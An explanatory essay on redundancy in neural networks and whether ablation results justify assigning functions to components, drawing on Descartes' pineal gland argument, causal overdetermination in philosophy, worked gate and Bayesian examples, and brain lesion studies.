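# Redundancy in neural networks, and whether a component's function can be inferred from its being the only one

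## The argument from uniqueness, and the parts of a neural network

A neural network is redundant with respect to a function if it can still perform that function after losing a part that serves it. Redundancy complicates interpretability, the study of how trained networks turn inputs into outputs. Researchers often infer what a part does by removing it and measuring how much worse the network performs. When they do this, they assume that no other part does the same thing or could take it over, which is referred to here as the uniqueness premise.

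People drew conclusions from uniqueness long before neural networks existed. The best-known case is René Descartes (1596–1650), who held that the pineal gland, a tiny organ in the middle of the head, is the principal seat of the soul because he could find only one. He was wrong about the gland, which secretes the hormone melatonin, but he stated his reasoning explicitly enough for others to challenge each step.

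### Descartes and the pineal gland

In his *Dioptrics* of 1637 Descartes had mentioned a small gland as the seat of the "common sense", the faculty that older psychology credited with combining the reports of the separate senses. Readers wanted to know more. On 29 January 1640 he replied to Lazare Meyssonnier, a professor of surgery in Lyon, in a letter that Lanska (2025), in *The Dynamic Pineal Gland in Text and Paratext*, quotes at length. He chose this gland, he explained, because he knew of no other part of the brain "which is not double". Nine years later Descartes, in *Passions of the Soul*, gave the same reason in article 32, after naming the gland in article 31 as the place where the soul exercises its functions most directly. The argument runs roughly like this:

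1. We have two eyes, two ears and two hands, yet we have only one thought of one thing at a time.
2. So the two impressions that come from a pair of sense organs must unite somewhere in the body before they reach the soul.
3. They can unite only in a part that is itself single.
4. Every part of the brain except the pineal gland is double.
5. Therefore they unite in the pineal gland, and the soul has its principal seat there.

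The argument depends mostly on premise 3. Descartes gave a version of it on 30 July 1640, arguing that because the soul is one and indivisible, the part of the body most immediately joined to it should be single too. In December he considered an alternative, that the soul might be joined to no solid part at all, but only to the "animal spirits", the fine vapour that physiologists of his day thought filled the cavities of the brain and ran along the nerves. He dismissed this as absurd, since the spirits come and go like the water of a river.

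A more obvious problem with premise 4 is that the pituitary gland is also single, small and on the midline. Descartes knew this, and in a letter of 24 December 1640 to his friend Marin Mersenne he gave two reasons for ruling it out. The pituitary sits beneath the brain, in a hollow of the skull, so he did not count it as part of the brain. It also cannot move, and he thought our own experience of imagining shows that the seat of the common sense must be mobile. He excluded the cerebellum's worm-like appendage, another midline structure, because it divides into two halves. The search for a single part therefore left two candidates, the pineal and the pituitary, and Descartes needed a criterion other than singleness to choose between them.

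Descartes's grounds were not good. Lanska points out that the rear part of the pituitary consists largely of nerve fibres that project from the brain, and Descartes had no observations of the pineal gland moving. His mechanical theory of sensation and action required it to tilt and so steer the spirits. When Mersenne passed on the objection that no nerve runs to the gland, Descartes replied in April 1641 that this supported his view, because a nerve would have tied the gland to one sense, while the common sense has to serve them all equally. He could probably have reconciled almost any anatomical finding with his view in this way.

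### What the critics attacked

Few people accepted Descartes' theory of the pineal gland in his lifetime and almost nobody did afterwards, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descartes and the Pineal Gland*. The English physician Thomas Willis objected in 1664 that animals with hardly any imagination or memory have a pineal gland "large and fair enough". He reasoned that if the gland produced those faculties, these animals should have a smaller one. Andrault (2018), in *Human Brain and Human Mind*, replies that the size of the gland need not change what it does in a creature that also has a thinking soul. Willis had shown only that the gland is not sufficient for thought, which Descartes had never claimed.

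The Danish anatomist Niels Steensen did more harm to Descartes' account in a 1665 lecture in Paris, where he used evidence from dissection to contradict Descartes' anatomical statements one by one. He found that the gland does not hang in the middle of the brain's cavities, that it is surrounded by veins rather than arteries, and that it could not lean from side to side without breaking. Louis de La Forge, a follower of Descartes, answered that a living brain might be less compacted than the head of a dead calf. Andrault stresses that Steensen confined himself to anatomy and drew no conclusion about the soul. His findings undermined the mechanism by which the gland was supposed to work, but they barely affected the five steps above, since a gland that cannot move may still be the only unpaired part of the brain.

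The French physician La Mettrie attacked premise 3, the one that needed attacking, in *Treatise on the soul*, which first appeared clandestinely in Paris in 1745. He denied that the unity of experience requires a corresponding unity in its seat. If he is right, we can't identify that seat by counting glands. A single thought might arise from the joint activity of many parts, as a single chord arises from several strings.

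Premise 3 remained in use after the pineal gland lost its place as the supposed seat of the soul. In 1712 the Italian physician Giovanni Maria Lancisi moved that seat to the corpus callosum, the thick band of fibres that joins the two halves of the brain, partly because it is also unpaired. Johann Gottfried Zinn cut the corpus callosum in dogs and published the results in 1749. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats his experiments as a refutation of Lancisi, but *Intrinsic organization of the corpus callosum* (Barbaresi, Fabri and colleagues, 2024) reports that Lancisi's hypothesis held until the end of the eighteenth century.

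The search for a single organ of the soul lasted about as long. In 1796 the German anatomist Samuel Thomas Soemmerring placed it in the fluid of the brain's cavities, close to the option Descartes had thought too absurd to consider. Hagner (1992), in *The Soul and the Brain Between Anatomy and Naturphilosophie in the Early Nineteenth Century*, notes that Soemmerring kept Descartes's assumption that body and soul interact where the incoming and outgoing nerve signals meet. In 1798 Franz Joseph Gall proposed that the mind has several independent organs in the cerebral cortex, which ended the demand for a single part.

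Surgeons later repeated Zinn's operation on people. From the 1940s they cut the corpus callosum, the largest bundle of fibres in the brain, in patients with severe epilepsy to stop seizures from spreading. Examiners found no appreciable change in the patients' behaviour or intellectual ability, but they had not thought to test each hemisphere separately. Roger Sperry and Michael Gazzaniga then devised tests that send a stimulus to one hemisphere at a time. Barbaresi and colleagues recount that these tests showed that the corpus callosum integrates what the two hemispheres receive, and that the left is dominant for speech and calculation and the right for spatial tasks.

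Sperry and Gazzaniga's finding also shows that the word "double" is ambiguous, because it can refer to shape or to function. Descartes meant that a part has a mirror-image twin. The two hemispheres are double in that sense, but the right one can't substitute for the left in speech. Conversely, a part with a unique shape can share its function with one that looks quite different.

### From organs to components

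A surgeon can remove a kidney from a healthy donor, and the donor's blood stays clean. We don't make Descartes' kind of mistake and infer that the missing kidney never filtered anything, because we know that there is a second kidney and where to find it. If we had never looked inside a body, the donor's good health would be quite strong evidence that the removed kidney was useless.

Interpretability researchers are closer to that second position. They remove part of a network, then assign that part a function if the network's behaviour changes and conclude that it has none if the behaviour stays the same. Both conclusions depend on the uniqueness premise. Behaviour can stay the same because another part was already doing the same job, and it can change by less than the removed part contributed because other parts made up some of the loss. Whether either conclusion is justified depends as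 much on logic as on experiment, but answering that question first requires knowing what parts a network has.

The smallest unit of a neural network is the neuron. It takes a list of numbers x, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant b, and passes the total through a simple non-linear function f:

a = f(w · x + b)

The result a is the neuron's activation. Training sets the weights by adjusting them a little at a time to improve the network's outputs, and no programmer assigns a neuron its job. A layer is a group of units that operate at the same stage of the calculation. The layer's activations form a list of numbers, or vector, which can be pictured as a point in a space with one dimension per number. A direction in this activation space is a fixed pattern of increases and decreases across many neurons.

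Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019 and which researchers have dissected ever since because of its modest size, has 12 layers and uses vectors of 768 numbers. Each of its layers contains two sorts of machinery:

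- **Attention heads** move information between positions in the text. For each token, a head calculates how much weight to give to that token and to each earlier one, and forms a weighted sum of information drawn from their vectors. GPT-2 small has 12 heads in each layer, 144 in all.
- **The MLP** (multilayer perceptron) works on one position at a time. It consists of a bank of neurons, 3,072 per layer in GPT-2 small, which take in the vector at that position and produce a new one from it.

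Neither of them replaces the vector that it receives. Each adds its output to it. If x is the vector at some position when it enters a layer, then, leaving aside some rescaling,

x′ = x + (sum of the outputs of the heads)

x″ = x′ + (output of the MLP)

and x″ goes on to the next layer. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. It is the reason that duplication comes so easily to transformers. Two heads in different layers can add the same vector to the total, and nothing in the design prevents it. Later parts, moreover, take the total as their input, so when one term goes missing their own outputs may change.

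After the last layer the model converts the final vector into one score for every token in its vocabulary. These scores are the logits. A function called softmax turns them into probabilities, and it has the convenient property that the difference between two logits fixes the ratio of the two probabilities:

p(A) / p(B) = e^(logit of A − logit of B)

Much of the research therefore measures the logit margin, which is the score for the right answer minus the score for a competing one. At a margin of 0 the two answers are equally probable, and at a margin of 3 the right answer is about twenty times as probable as its competitor.

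### Ablation and patching

From here on, a component is any part of a network that we can single out and change: a neuron, an attention head, a whole layer, or a direction in activation space. Subtracting a direction from a network's activations takes a few lines of code, whereas no surgeon can cut a pattern of activity out of a brain.

Ablation removes a component's contribution by replacing its activation with zero, its average over many inputs, or its value on some other input. The rest of the network then runs with its weights unchanged. Suppose a model is given the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", and its logit for the right answer, Paris, is 4 points higher than its logit for Rome. If ablating one attention head reduces this margin to 1, the head seems to have been responsible for 3 of the 4 points.

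Patching also overwrites a component's activation, but with the value it takes on another chosen input. The researcher runs the network on "The Colosseum is in the city of", where it favours Rome, and overwrites one head's activation with the value recorded from the Eiffel Tower prompt. If the margin swings towards Paris, that head's activation carries information about which landmark the text mentions. Ablation tests whether the behaviour depends on the component, while patching tests whether the component carries the information that distinguishes two particular inputs.

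### Duplicates, degeneracy, backups and distributed representations

A function can survive the loss of a component for several reasons, and biologists had distinguished some of them before interpretability researchers needed to.

A duplicate is a second component that does the same thing under the same conditions. Two attention heads are duplicates if they both copy the name "Mary" to the end of exactly the same sentences. Whitacre and Bender (2010) call this pure redundancy in *Networked buffering*, and require the two components to have identical functions in every context.

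Degeneracy is a looser relation, in which differently built components do the same thing in some conditions and different things in others. Whitacre (2010), in *Degeneracy*, gives the example of a family of yeast genes for adhesins, proteins involved in how cells stick. The genes normally play separate roles in development but can perform one another's functions when their expression levels change. In a network, one head might continue any repeated sequence while another copies only people's names. Either head would then supply a repeated name, but only the first would continue a repeated string of digits.

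Degenerate components can also cover for parts they have nothing in common with. Whitacre and Bender describe a system in which some units can do task X or Y, and others Y or Z. If Z needs more units and X has some to spare, the spare units switch from X to Y, which frees other units to switch from Y to Z, even though no unit can do both X and Z. In their simulations of proteins, such systems withstood disturbance better than purely redundant ones with the same total capabilities. A trained network does not reassign its parts while it runs, so the result does not carry over directly, but it suggests that looking for a component similar to the one removed is not always enough.

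A backup is a component that matters little in the intact network but more once another is removed. For example, head B might add 0.1 to the logit margin in the intact network, and 2 after a researcher ablates head A. Head B may also do unrelated work while head A is intact, in which case the arrangement is degenerate as well.

A distributed representation differs from duplicates and backups, which preserve a function because another component can perform it. In a distributed representation, a pattern over many neurons carries a feature (a property of the input, such as the text being in French), and no neuron carries it alone. For example, three neurons that are each either on or off can encode eight animals, with on-off-on standing for "cat". None of the three is the cat neuron, and none is a spare. Without the third neuron, the network can no longer tell a cat from the animal coded on-off-off.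 When the pattern extends over hundreds of neurons, which often happens because networks represent many features with shared neurons, losing one usually makes only a slight difference.

The following table uses invented figures to show what a researcher would measure in each case. A and B are the components under study, and the intact network has a logit margin of 4.

| Arrangement | Margin without A | Margin without B | Margin without both |
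|---|---|---|---|
| Only A does the work | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Duplicates, either of which is enough | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Duplicates whose outputs add up | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Degenerate pair, on an input that both handle | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Degenerate pair, on an input that only A handles | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| B is a backup for A | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| A and B are two of 100 neurons that share a feature equally | 3.96 | 3.96 | 3.92 |

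Removing B alone leaves the margin at 4 whether B plays no part in the behaviour or could produce most or all of it on its own. A researcher who ablates only B cannot tell these two cases apart.

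## When being the only one justifies an inference about function

Suppose that A is a component of a network and F is something the network does, such as completing a sentence with the right name. There are three common ways of arguing about whether A does F:

1. Elimination: only A could do F, and the network does F, so A does F.
2. Damage: removing A abolishes F, so F is A's function.
3. No damage: removing A changes nothing, so A does not do F.

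Descartes argued by elimination, while interpretability researchers mostly argue from whether removing a component damages the network's performance. Uniqueness matters to arguments from elimination, from damage and from the lack of damage, but at a different step in each.

### Where uniqueness enters

The argument by elimination is valid, so if its conclusion is false, one of its premises must be false. The premise that only A could do F requires that the list of candidates is complete, that no other candidate can do F, and that a single component does F. The last requirement is easy to overlook. Suppose that a hundred neurons produce F together. We could examine ninety-nine of them, find correctly that none can produce F on its own, and conclude that the hundredth does. We would credit whichever neuron we left until last.

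The argument from no damage assumes that if A does F, and no other component does F or could take it over, then removing A will harm F. If removing A does no harm, then either A does not do F, or another component does or could. To conclude that A does not do F, we have to rule out the second possibility, which means establishing the full uniqueness premise. We also have to test the right inputs, since removing a head that copies names will make no difference on sentences without names.

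The argument from damage doesn't have to assume that component A is the only one that performs function F. If removing A eliminates F, then nothing else took over, at least on the inputs tested and with the other weights unchanged. This is evidence that A has no adequate substitute. But other components may be just as necessary for F, so A may not be the only one that performs it.

When researchers call A "the mechanism" for F, they again imply that A is the only one. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) object to this step in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*. In their example, a researcher overwrites the activations in one layer and finds that the model refuses requests more or less often. The result supports the claim that intervening there changes refusal under the conditions tested, but it does not show that the researcher has found the refusal mechanism, because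 the experiment leaves open what effect the same intervention would have elsewhere in the network.

### Necessity and function

Even if removing A eliminates F entirely, this shows only that F needs A. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, defines necessity and sufficiency without reference to what a component does. Under its definitions, a component is necessary for a behaviour if the behaviour disappears when the component is removed, and sufficient if the behaviour occurs when only that component is active.

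A forest fire needs both oxygen and a match, but we don't usually say that the oxygen caused it. In *Causes and Explanations*, Halpern and Pearl treat this as a choice about how to model the fire. Oxygen can count as a cause only if we make it a variable, as we might for fires on Mount Everest, instead of leaving it in the background. Researchers face a similar choice when they decide which components to remove and which behaviours to compare.

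A network may need a component only because it supplies a constant. Suppose a neuron outputs about 2.5 whatever the input. The later layers have adjusted to that number during training, so setting it to zero disrupts their computation, even though the neuron carries no information about the input. Yavuz (2026) reports neurons much like this in a small language model in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*.

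Other components give general support. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, zeroed five attention heads in a Qwen language model that was answering questions about adding and subtracting clock times. The log-probability of the right answer fell by 1.875, which cut its probability to roughly 15% of its original value. The largest fall on any other kind of question was 0.486. Restoring the leading head's original activation over the prompt repaired 82% of the damage. So far, these results suggest that the leading head does time arithmetic.

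Quirke then copied the head's activation from an addition question into a matched subtraction question. If the head carried the instruction to add, this should have raised the log-probability of the addition question's answer, and it did, by 1.209. But when the copied activation came from a question that asked for the same operation as the target, the log-probability of the source question's answer rose by more, 1.338. The head was carrying broad information about its prompt, which damaging the head had not revealed. Similarly, if removing a transistor stops one video game from starting, the transistor need not be specific to that game.

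### Two gates

The simplest arrangements in which single removals mislead us have two inputs, A and B, and one output, C. In an OR gate, C is on if at least one input is on. In an AND gate, C is on only if both are. A network can build either gate with ReLU, a function that returns its input if that is positive and zero otherwise:

OR: C = 1 − ReLU(1 − A − B)

AND: C = ReLU(A + B − 1)

Suppose that both inputs are on, so that each equals 1, and that ablating an input sets it to 0.

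| Gate | C when intact | C without A | C without B | C without both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| AND | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the OR gate, the argument from no damage implies that neither A nor B turns C on. Yet C goes off when we remove both, and nothing else could have been turning it on. In the AND gate, the argument from damage implies that turning C on is A's function and also B's, although neither can do it alone.

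Patching can also miss components, but which ones it misses depends on the direction of the patch. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) distinguishes "noising", which copies activations from an altered prompt into a run on the original, from "denoising", which copies them the other way. Noising, like ablation here, finds both inputs to the AND gate but neither input to the OR gate. Denoising does the reverse, because switching on one input is enough for the OR gate but not for the AND gate.

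Automated searches can also fail on an OR gate. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), the source of the OR formula above, tests three search methods on a tiny transformer in which two heads feed an OR gate. Each method looks for a circuit, meaning a subset of components and connections that produces a given behaviour. One method, ACDC, goes through the connections in turn and removes those that seem to make no difference. It removed the first head it came to and then had to keep the other, so the search order decided which head ended up in the circuit. Another method also found only one head, and the third found neither.

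An OR gate with both inputs on is an example of what philosophers call overdetermination, in which an effect has several causes and each would have been enough. In their usual example, Suzy and Billy throw rocks that hit a bottle at the same moment. In preemption, one cause prevents another from operating, as when Suzy's rock breaks the bottle first and Billy's flies through the place where it stood. A duplicate component is like Billy's rock in overdetermination, since it is at work in the intact network, while a backup that stays inactive until a researcher removes another component is like his rock in preemption.

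### How philosophers repaired the counterfactual test

Ablation is a version of the legal but-for test, under which c caused e if e would not have happened without c. The test gives the wrong answer in both stories, because the bottle would have broken without Suzy.

David Lewis, who proposed the best-known counterfactual theory of causation in 1973, tried to solve the problem with chains. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) illustrates his solution with two assassins, one of whom holds back when he sees the other pull her trigger. The victim would have died even without her shot. But without it her bullet would not have been in the air, and once it is, the death depends on it because her partner has already held back. Lewis counted c as a cause of e if a chain of such dependences connects them.

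This doesn't work for Suzy, because Billy's rock is already on its way, so the bottle's breaking doesn't depend on hers at any stage. Allowing chains also makes too many things count as causes. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks because of it and survives because of ducking, but it would be odd to say that the boulder caused the hiker to survive.

By 2000 Lewis had replaced dependence with influence, which covers whether, when and how an event happens. If Suzy's rock had been lighter, the bottle would have broken differently, while a small change to Billy's throw would have made no difference. Critics replied that this counts too many things as causes. Rain in December that delays a forest fire from January to February influences the fire, but few people would say the rain caused it. Lewis set simultaneous overdetermination aside, arguing that people have no clear judgements about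 it. This limits how useful his account is here, because the OR gate is a case of simultaneous overdetermination.

Halpern and Pearl dealt with this by allowing us to test for dependence after changing other things. Two arsonists each drop a match in a dry forest, and either match alone would burn it down. If the second arsonist had not dropped his match, the fire would depend on the first, so the first match is a cause. The same reasoning applies to the second match. Halpern and Pearl's definition includes further conditions so that Billy's late throw does not also count as a cause.

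Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, tightened the rule. When we test a suspected cause, we may hold other variables at their actual values, but we may not give them new ones. Billy's rock did not hit the bottle. If we hold that fixed and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle does not break, so her throw is a cause. In the OR gate, neither input passes the test alone but the pair does, so Halpern calls the pair the cause and each input part of it. In the AND gate, each input is a cause by itself. The modified definition suits interpretability well because it distinguishes these two arrangements, which need different descriptions.

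Dyrkolbotn (2017), in *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality*, objects that Halpern's test of whether Suzy's throw was a cause relies on a situation that his own model rules out, since Billy never misses an intact bottle. He also objects to Halpern's treatment of a case in which Jane gives Bob half a lethal dose of poison while Julie gives him a whole one. Under Halpern's definition, Jane is not even part of the cause of Bob's death, because changing Julie's action alone would have saved him. Dyrkolbotn thinks that Jane contributed, and that we should treat a candidate as a contributor unless some actual fact shows that something blocked it. The fact that Billy's rock did not hit shows this for Billy, but no fact shows it for Jane.

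Both points are easier to handle in a neural network than in a story about rocks. A researcher can look up whether component B was active in the intact run, which is the sort of evidence Dyrkolbotn asks for. The researcher can also carry out Halpern's test literally by ablating A while holding B at its original activation. However, both checks require knowing which component is B.

### Why ablating one component at a time misses causes

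Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, argues that interpretability has inherited these problems along with the counterfactual test. If researchers ablate or patch one component at a time, they will systematically miss redundant causes. His main example is a pair of neurons that both excite a third, whose response levels off. Here is a version with invented numbers. Let a₁ and a₂ be 1 when the two neurons are on and 0 when they are off, and let the third neuron's activation be

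c = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = −3 + 6a₁ + 6a₂

With both neurons on, c is almost exactly 1. With only one on, it is 0.95, and with neither, it is 0.05. Removing either neuron lowers c by about 0.05, while removing both lowers it by about 0.95. Each neuron adds to z independently of the other, so the redundancy comes entirely from c levelling off near 1.

The neurons also don't have to be duplicates. Mueller imagines one that detects geographical terms and another that detects political terms, both of which excite a neuron that predicts the names of countries. The first two may look interchangeable on a narrow set of questions, but more varied questions would distinguish them. This is one reason he recommends diverse test data.

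Mueller writes that in cases of preemption, simple ablation would reveal the active component but not its backup, which shows up only after the active one is removed. This is true if the backup compensates for only part of the loss. If the backup compensates fully, removing the active component changes nothing, just as removing Suzy's throw changes nothing, and ablation misses both components.

No one can test every combination of components, since the 144 heads of GPT-2 small alone form 10,296 pairs and about 2 × 10⁴³ subsets. Ablation studies may miss some components as a result, and Mueller argues that even a few omissions could matter because they may not be random. If networks store some kinds of information more redundantly than others, ablation studies will tend to hide those kinds. He also notes that researchers usually discard effects below a threshold, so they could miss a redundant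 component even if it showed a small effect.

He recommends keeping the counterfactual test, because a network is one of the few systems in which we can carry out almost any intervention. He proposes switching components on where they are normally off as well as removing them, searching over sets of components, and developing methods on toy models with built-in redundancy. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) has since used overdetermination and preemption as the two target patterns for its synthetic tests.

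Mueller acknowledges an important limit to his argument. As of 2024, researchers had found preemption in large language models but had not yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination. Causes in a network often add up, in which case removing any one of them makes a measurable difference.

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) sorts the connections in language models into AND gates, OR gates and "adders", whose inputs contribute independently. In the AND gates, removing one connection did about as much damage as removing two. In the adders, it did much less damage than removing two, and in the OR gates it had little effect. These results are what the sorting predicts, although removing a connection that does nothing would also have little effect.

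*Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) reports a stronger case, in a language model with logical operations built into its MLP. Ablating a unit that separates function words such as "the" from content words changed next-token log-probabilities by less than 0.001. The paper attributes this small effect to "redundancy, not irrelevance". Further evidence for redundancy is that ablating a whole block of units did more damage than the single ablations combined. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) constructs theoretical cases in which patching any one component is enough to produce the behaviour, but ablating any one does not remove it.

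### How much a null result is worth

How far redundancy weakens the argument from no damage depends on how common it is. The following example uses invented numbers. Before the experiment, the probability that a component does F is 0.2. Ablating it causes visible damage with probability

- 0.95 if it does F and has no duplicate,
- 0.1 if it does F and has a duplicate,
- 0.05 if it does not do F.

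Suppose that we ablate the component and see no damage. If duplicates are impossible, Bayes' theorem gives

P(does F | no damage) = (0.2 × 0.05) / (0.2 × 0.05 + 0.8 × 0.95) ≈ 0.01

The null result has almost settled the matter. Now suppose that 70% of the components that do F have a duplicate. The probability of seeing no damage from a component that does F is then 0.3 × 0.05 + 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.645, and

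P(does F | no damage) = (0.2 × 0.645) / (0.2 × 0.645 + 0.8 × 0.95) ≈ 0.15

The probability that the component does F has only fallen from 0.2 to 0.15, so we have learned very little. Nearly all of the remaining 0.15 comes from the possibility that the component does F and has a duplicate.

| Share of components doing F that have a duplicate | P(does F) after no damage | P(does F) after damage |
|---|---|---|
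| 0% | 0.01 | 0.83 |
| 10% | 0.03 | 0.81 |
| 70% | 0.15 | 0.64 |
| 100% | 0.19 | 0.33 |

Duplicates also weaken the argument from damage, though less severely at first. When most of the components that do F can be ablated without visible harm, a larger share of the damage we see comes from ablating components that don't do F.

We can therefore learn something from removing a component without being certain that it is unique. If only one component in ten has a duplicate, a null result is still good evidence. But we need some reason to think that duplicates are rare, and a null result from a single ablation can't provide one.

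### What can justify the premise

We could list every component and show that none of the others can do F. Listing heads or neurons is easy because we have the network's full specification, but we would still have to find out what each one can do. The directions in a 768-dimensional space can't be listed, because there are infinitely many. Descartes' inventory failed in a similar way. He looked for parts of the brain with no mirror image, which is a fact about shape, and then had to find other grounds for excluding the pituitary.

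If the architecture forces everything that F depends on through A, then A is a bottleneck and there is no route around it. Mueller notes that the whole residual stream at the end of a transformer layer is such a bottleneck, but that we have no reason to expect one at the level of single neurons or heads, which are easier for people to interpret. Even when A is a bottleneck, that doesn't show what A computes. It may only pass information along, like a cable that is the only connection between two buildings.

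Of these four justifications, this one comes closest to Descartes' own reasoning, since he too thought that separate signals had to meet in a single place. To justify this, he would have had to trace the signals' routes and find that they met in the pineal gland, but he instead worked backwards from the unity of experience.

**Training is less likely to produce a second copy of A** if the copy would use capacity that the network needs for something else. This lowers the share in the table, but not to zero. The effect depends on the network, since one with spare capacity may lose nothing by keeping a copy. Descartes could not have used this argument, because he held that nearly every part of the brain is double, so any drawback of duplication had not prevented it elsewhere. He could have replied that a second seat would give us two thoughts of the same thing at once, but that assumes that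 two seats could not agree.

In a joint-removal test, we remove A together with the components that might replace it. In the Bayesian example, suppose we can identify A's possible duplicate and remove it first. If removing A still does no further damage, the probability that A does F falls from 0.15 to about 0.01. Interaction scores and Shapley values quantify such comparisons.

It is hard to know which components to remove together. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) counts components as unimportant on a given input only if we can remove any combination of them without changing the output. Removing them all at once is not a sufficient test, because their effects may cancel. If one component adds 2 to the logit margin and another subtracts 2, removing both leaves the margin unchanged, but removing either one alone shifts it. Removing them one at a time is not sufficient either,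 because a duplicate can make up for the component removed. Twenty components have more than a million combinations, so the method samples them. It draws some partial removals at random and finds others by optimising for the most harmful ones.

Neither Descartes nor those who chose other organs had an experiment of this kind. Zinn's operations on the corpus callosum tested a single candidate, and we could object that another part might have taken over its work. Lancisi, who had placed the soul there, could not have made that objection so easily. Anyone who accepts that only one part could be the seat of the soul must also accept that no other part could take over, which makes removing that one part a decisive test.

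## What brain lesions and gene knockouts have shown

Neurologists have inferred what parts of the brain do from the effects of damage since the nineteenth century, and geneticists now delete genes to infer what those genes do. They have tried this kind of inference on far more cases than interpretability researchers have and documented many of its failures.

### Single and double dissociations

The physician Paul Broca reported that patients with damage to the lower part of the left frontal lobe had more trouble producing speech than understanding it. The neurologist Karl Wernicke found the reverse in patients with damage to the upper rear part of the left temporal lobe. Price (2018), in *The evolution of cognitive models*, describes these findings as the most famous example of a double dissociation, which researchers took to mean that producing and understanding speech are independent.

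A single dissociation is weaker evidence of a region's function than a double dissociation. Suppose damage to region a disrupts task A but not task B. Zavaglia, Forkert and colleagues (2016), in *Technical considerations of a game-theoretical approach for lesion symptom mapping*, point out that we can't tell whether the damage hit a process specific to A or caused a more general impairment. A may be the harder task. But if damage to another region, b, disrupts B and spares A, difficulty can't explain both results, because A can't be both harder and easier than B. Many researchers therefore treated this pattern, a double dissociation, as the gold standard for assigning functions to regions.

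A double dissociation shows that two tasks don't depend on exactly the same parts, but the tasks may still share nearly all of them. Suppose that producing and understanding speech both need the same 98 components, and that each also needs one of its own. If one patient lost the component needed only for producing speech and another lost the one needed only for understanding it, we would see a perfect double dissociation. We might then conclude that the tasks use separate systems, even though each shares 98 of its 99 components with the other. *Systemic neuropsychology* adds that double dissociations can arise in artificial networks that spread their processing over many units and have no separate modules.

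Young, Hilgetag and Scannell (2000), in *On imputing function to structure from the behavioural effects of brain lesions*, used a simulation to test the logic of lesion studies. They damaged elements of a network based on data about the connections between the cortex and the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain, and calculated how far activity fell across it. They then applied each kind of inference that researchers had used to assign functions to brain structures. Every kind, including double dissociation, readily led to functions being assigned to the wrong structures. In such an interconnected network, damage to one part also changes the activity of others, so a deficit may result from lost activity in a part the surgeon didn't remove.

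Sometimes further damage even restores a function. Zavaglia and colleagues describe the Sprague effect, in which an animal loses part of its vision after damage to the visual cortex on one side of the brain. It partly recovers when researchers also damage the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure that helps to direct the eyes and head, on the other side. The usual explanation is that the two colliculi inhibit each other. Here is a simple model with invented numbers. Let L and R be the activity of the left and right colliculi, and let E be the excitation that each receives from the visual cortex on its own side and from elsewhere:

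L = E_L − 0.5R

R = E_R − 0.5L

The animal turns towards objects on its right if L is at least 1.

| State of the brain | E_L | E_R | L | R | Turns to the right? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | Yes |
| Without the left visual cortex | 1.5 | 3 | 0 | 3 | No |
| Without the left visual cortex and the right colliculus | 1.5 | – | 1.5 | – | Yes |

The third row shows that the animal can turn right without its left visual cortex, although the second row alone would suggest it can't. The left colliculus had enough excitation of its own to produce the turn, but the right colliculus was suppressing it. So even when removing a part abolishes a function, another part may still be capable of it.

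Young and colleagues used lesion effects to recover reliable information about which structures contributed to which functions in a simple network that reproduced normal, damaged and restored orienting. Their method also uses knowledge of the network's connections, which they consider necessary but not sufficient for such inferences.

Zavaglia and colleagues argue that measuring a region's contribution strictly requires testing every combination of intact and damaged regions. They divided each hemisphere into eight regions, which gives 256 combinations per hemisphere. Their 148 stroke patients had at most 77 of these combinations in the left hemisphere and 72 in the right, so they trained a model to predict scores for the rest before calculating each region's Shapley value, a measure of its average contribution.

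### Tasks with no necessary area

The patient H.M., one of the best-known lesion cases, could form almost no new memories after a surgeon removed most of the hippocampus on both sides of his brain to treat his epilepsy. *How to Characterize the Function of a Brain Region* (Genon, Reid and colleagues, 2018) uses his case to illustrate how researchers infer a function from its loss. Patients who lose the hippocampus on only one side usually have much milder memory problems, so a neurologist who had seen only such patients might have badly underestimated its importance.

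When brain scanning became common, researchers hoped to combine it with lesion studies. Lesions would identify the areas a task needs, scans of healthy people would identify the areas that are enough for it, and the task would be located where the two overlapped. Karl Friston and Cathy Price, who had shared this hope, explain in *Modules and brain mapping* (2011) why they gave it up. If either of two areas can perform a task, neither is necessary. If the same is true of larger combinations of areas, a task may have no necessary area. Genon and colleagues write that this led to "conceptual mourning" among brain mappers.

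Friston and Price's argument also predicts how often patients will have a deficit. Let p₁ and p₂ be the probabilities that a stroke damages area 1 and area 2, and assume for simplicity that damage to one area is independent of damage to the other.

If the task needs both areas: P(deficit) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

If either area is enough: P(deficit) = p₁p₂

If both probabilities are 0.2, the formulas give 0.36 and 0.04. They describe the AND gate and the OR gate of the previous section, with patients in place of ablations. When either area is enough for the task, we learn nothing about the task from patients with damage to only one area, however many we examine, unless we also find patients with damage to both.

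Strokes follow the blood vessels, so they tend to damage neighbouring areas together. An area may then look necessary only because strokes that damage it usually also damage the area next to it. Zavaglia and colleagues cite simulations in which such dependencies led to substantial errors when researchers analysed one region at a time.

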